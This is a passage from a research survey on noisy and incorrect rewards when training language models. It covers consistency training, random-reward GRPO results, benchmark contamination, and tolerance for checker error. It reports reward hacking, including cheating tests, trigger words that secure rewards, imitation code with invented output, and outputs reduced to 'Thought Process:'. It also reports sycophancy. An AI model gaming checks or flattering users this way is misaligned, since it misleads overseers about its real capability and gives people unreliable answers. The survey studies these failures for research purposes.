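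Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies between answers and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, whereas reward hacking, in which models tried to cheat a test, took many forms. The labels that two models gave for the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

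Selecting and revising answers seems to contribute to sycophancy. Training on a single unselected answer per prompt lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points on average, whereas asking the model to improve its own drafts raised it by 7.8 points. Earlier preference training strongly protected models against the increase. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base models but hardly changed in versions with instruction and preference training.

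The researchers also tested whether labels from a better model would help, by replacing up to half of the self-generated labels of a reward-hacking Llama 3.1 8B. Labels from the original instruction-tuned 8B model reduced the reward hacking further, but labels from the stronger 70B version made the treatment less effective.

Africa and Mani conclude that the source of a label mattered more than its quality. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they had GPT-4o lightly rewrite human answers, which made the answers less disruptive to train on. The comparison between weaker and stronger labellers shows that a developer can't assume a more capable labeller will produce better training data. It covers only one flaw in one small model, so it doesn't show that weaker labellers are better in general.

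As a side effect, consistency training raised the models' average score for complying with harmful requests from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The score is still low, but testing only for the original flaw would have missed the increase.

### Random and incorrect rewards

The strangest evidence about bad feedback comes from experiments that reward models at random. Most of them use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a checker gives each a reward, r, typically 1 or 0. Each answer's advantage is

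A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a coin toss decides the rewards, every answer has an average advantage of zero, so we would expect no progress.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found otherwise. They used several kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark.

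| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Random and incorrect rewards generally failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference between these models and the Qwen model to how often Qwen reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. Qwen's answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training on any of the rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to around 90% or more.

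With 65% of answers in code, those figures give an overall accuracy of 49.4%, which is the starting score. Raising the share to 90% with no other change would give 57.6%, and 100% would give 60.9%. Writing more answers in code therefore explains at most 11.5 of the 21.4 points gained from random rewards, unless the answers within each group also improved.

In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random rewards could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this bias is too small to be a useful learning signal, and also saw gains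 in Llama and QwQ models. They propose that stronger models gain because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random.

Other researchers doubted that the models had learned anything. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so Qwen had probably seen the problems in pretraining. On a newer benchmark, neither model could complete any of the problems. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

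The starting scores are also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven popular papers with official results and found that most had under-reported the models' scores before training. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the original when evaluated properly. Much of the apparent gain may have come from learning to present answers in the format the test expected. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds that, on a newer benchmark, scores on the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which also suggests that the models were learning the format.

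Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of random rewards. They found that the model's performance stayed flat under algorithms without GRPO's shortcuts, as theory predicts. GRPO improved the model in one run and made it worse in another.

The result for wrong answers has a simpler flaw, which is that some of those answers were right. Zhu and Kang rechecked the "incorrect" labels from Shao and colleagues' experiment and excluded 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct answers in an unexpected form or valid alternatives. A model trained on the remaining labels scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean labels, and about the same as one rewarded only for format.

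Contamination and format may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports such gains on newly generated problems. The study used two saved versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after 5 billion more tokens of more carefully chosen text. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

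The averages matter more than the best runs. With answers written by the earlier version, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80% in one run, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any real improvement has to draw on what the model learned earlier. This doesn't clearly show that capability, rather than data quality, is the limit, because the two versions of OLMo had the same number of parameters and differed mainly in a short period of training on better text.

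### How much checker error training tolerates

Most developers have checkers that are neither perfect nor random. For random errors, the quantity that matters is the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers, which researchers in this area call J. It equals 1 minus the sum of the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and the share of correct answers that it rejects, and it appears in Natarajan and colleagues' bound.

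With 20% errors of each kind, J is 0.6. Randomly flipping 20% of preference labels likewise multiplies a preference's distance from 50% by 0.6. When J is zero, the rewards contain no information about which answers are right, and when J is negative, wrong answers get higher rewards on average than right ones.

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two checkers on MATH-500. A program that compared answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

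The balance between the two kinds of error also matters. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs while randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with a perfect checker. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured tolerance of wrong feedback in more detail by training Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. They sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers to the same problem. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one point of clean training, and with 30% it was about two points lower. With 40% or more, it fell sharply. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for a loss of almost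 three points at 20%.

Errors in individual answers did more harm than errors that affected whole groups. Reversing the results of 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. The formula for the advantage suggests a reason. If all eight answers in a group are correct, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them, even if the whole group is reversed. But if only one of the eight loses its reward, its advantage is −2.6, which pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer.

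Tolerance for errors also varies between models. In another experiment from the survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model by reinforcement learning, 44 used a Qwen model, so the published limits may be too high for other model families.

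These limits apply to random errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) gave the checker consistent errors that a model could discover. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in a particular format, the model changed its format and eventually did almost as well as with a perfect checker. A checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word did much more harm.

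Gupta and Joshi report that in one set of these runs, training with a perfect checker led to a final accuracy of 85.6%. When the word "Certainly" guaranteed a reward, the model put it at the start of mostly sound solutions and reached 64.3%. When the word "python" guaranteed a reward, the model wrote imitation code with invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome, because a rare error can become common once a model learns to trigger it.

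Language models used as judges have blind spots of this kind that nobody planted. The survey describes a judge that tended to accept answers with a generic opening. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

If human raters prefer confident answers, their feedback could have a similar effect, because a model can learn to sound confident more easily than it can learn to be right. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments trained on human choices. The problem would be hard to detect from the rewards alone, because they rise whether the answers improve or the model has found a flaw in the raters' judgment.

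Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during RLVR training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. They therefore add audits, in which a more reliable source judges some of the answers. In their experiments, these audits led to fewer accepted errors and more correct answers.
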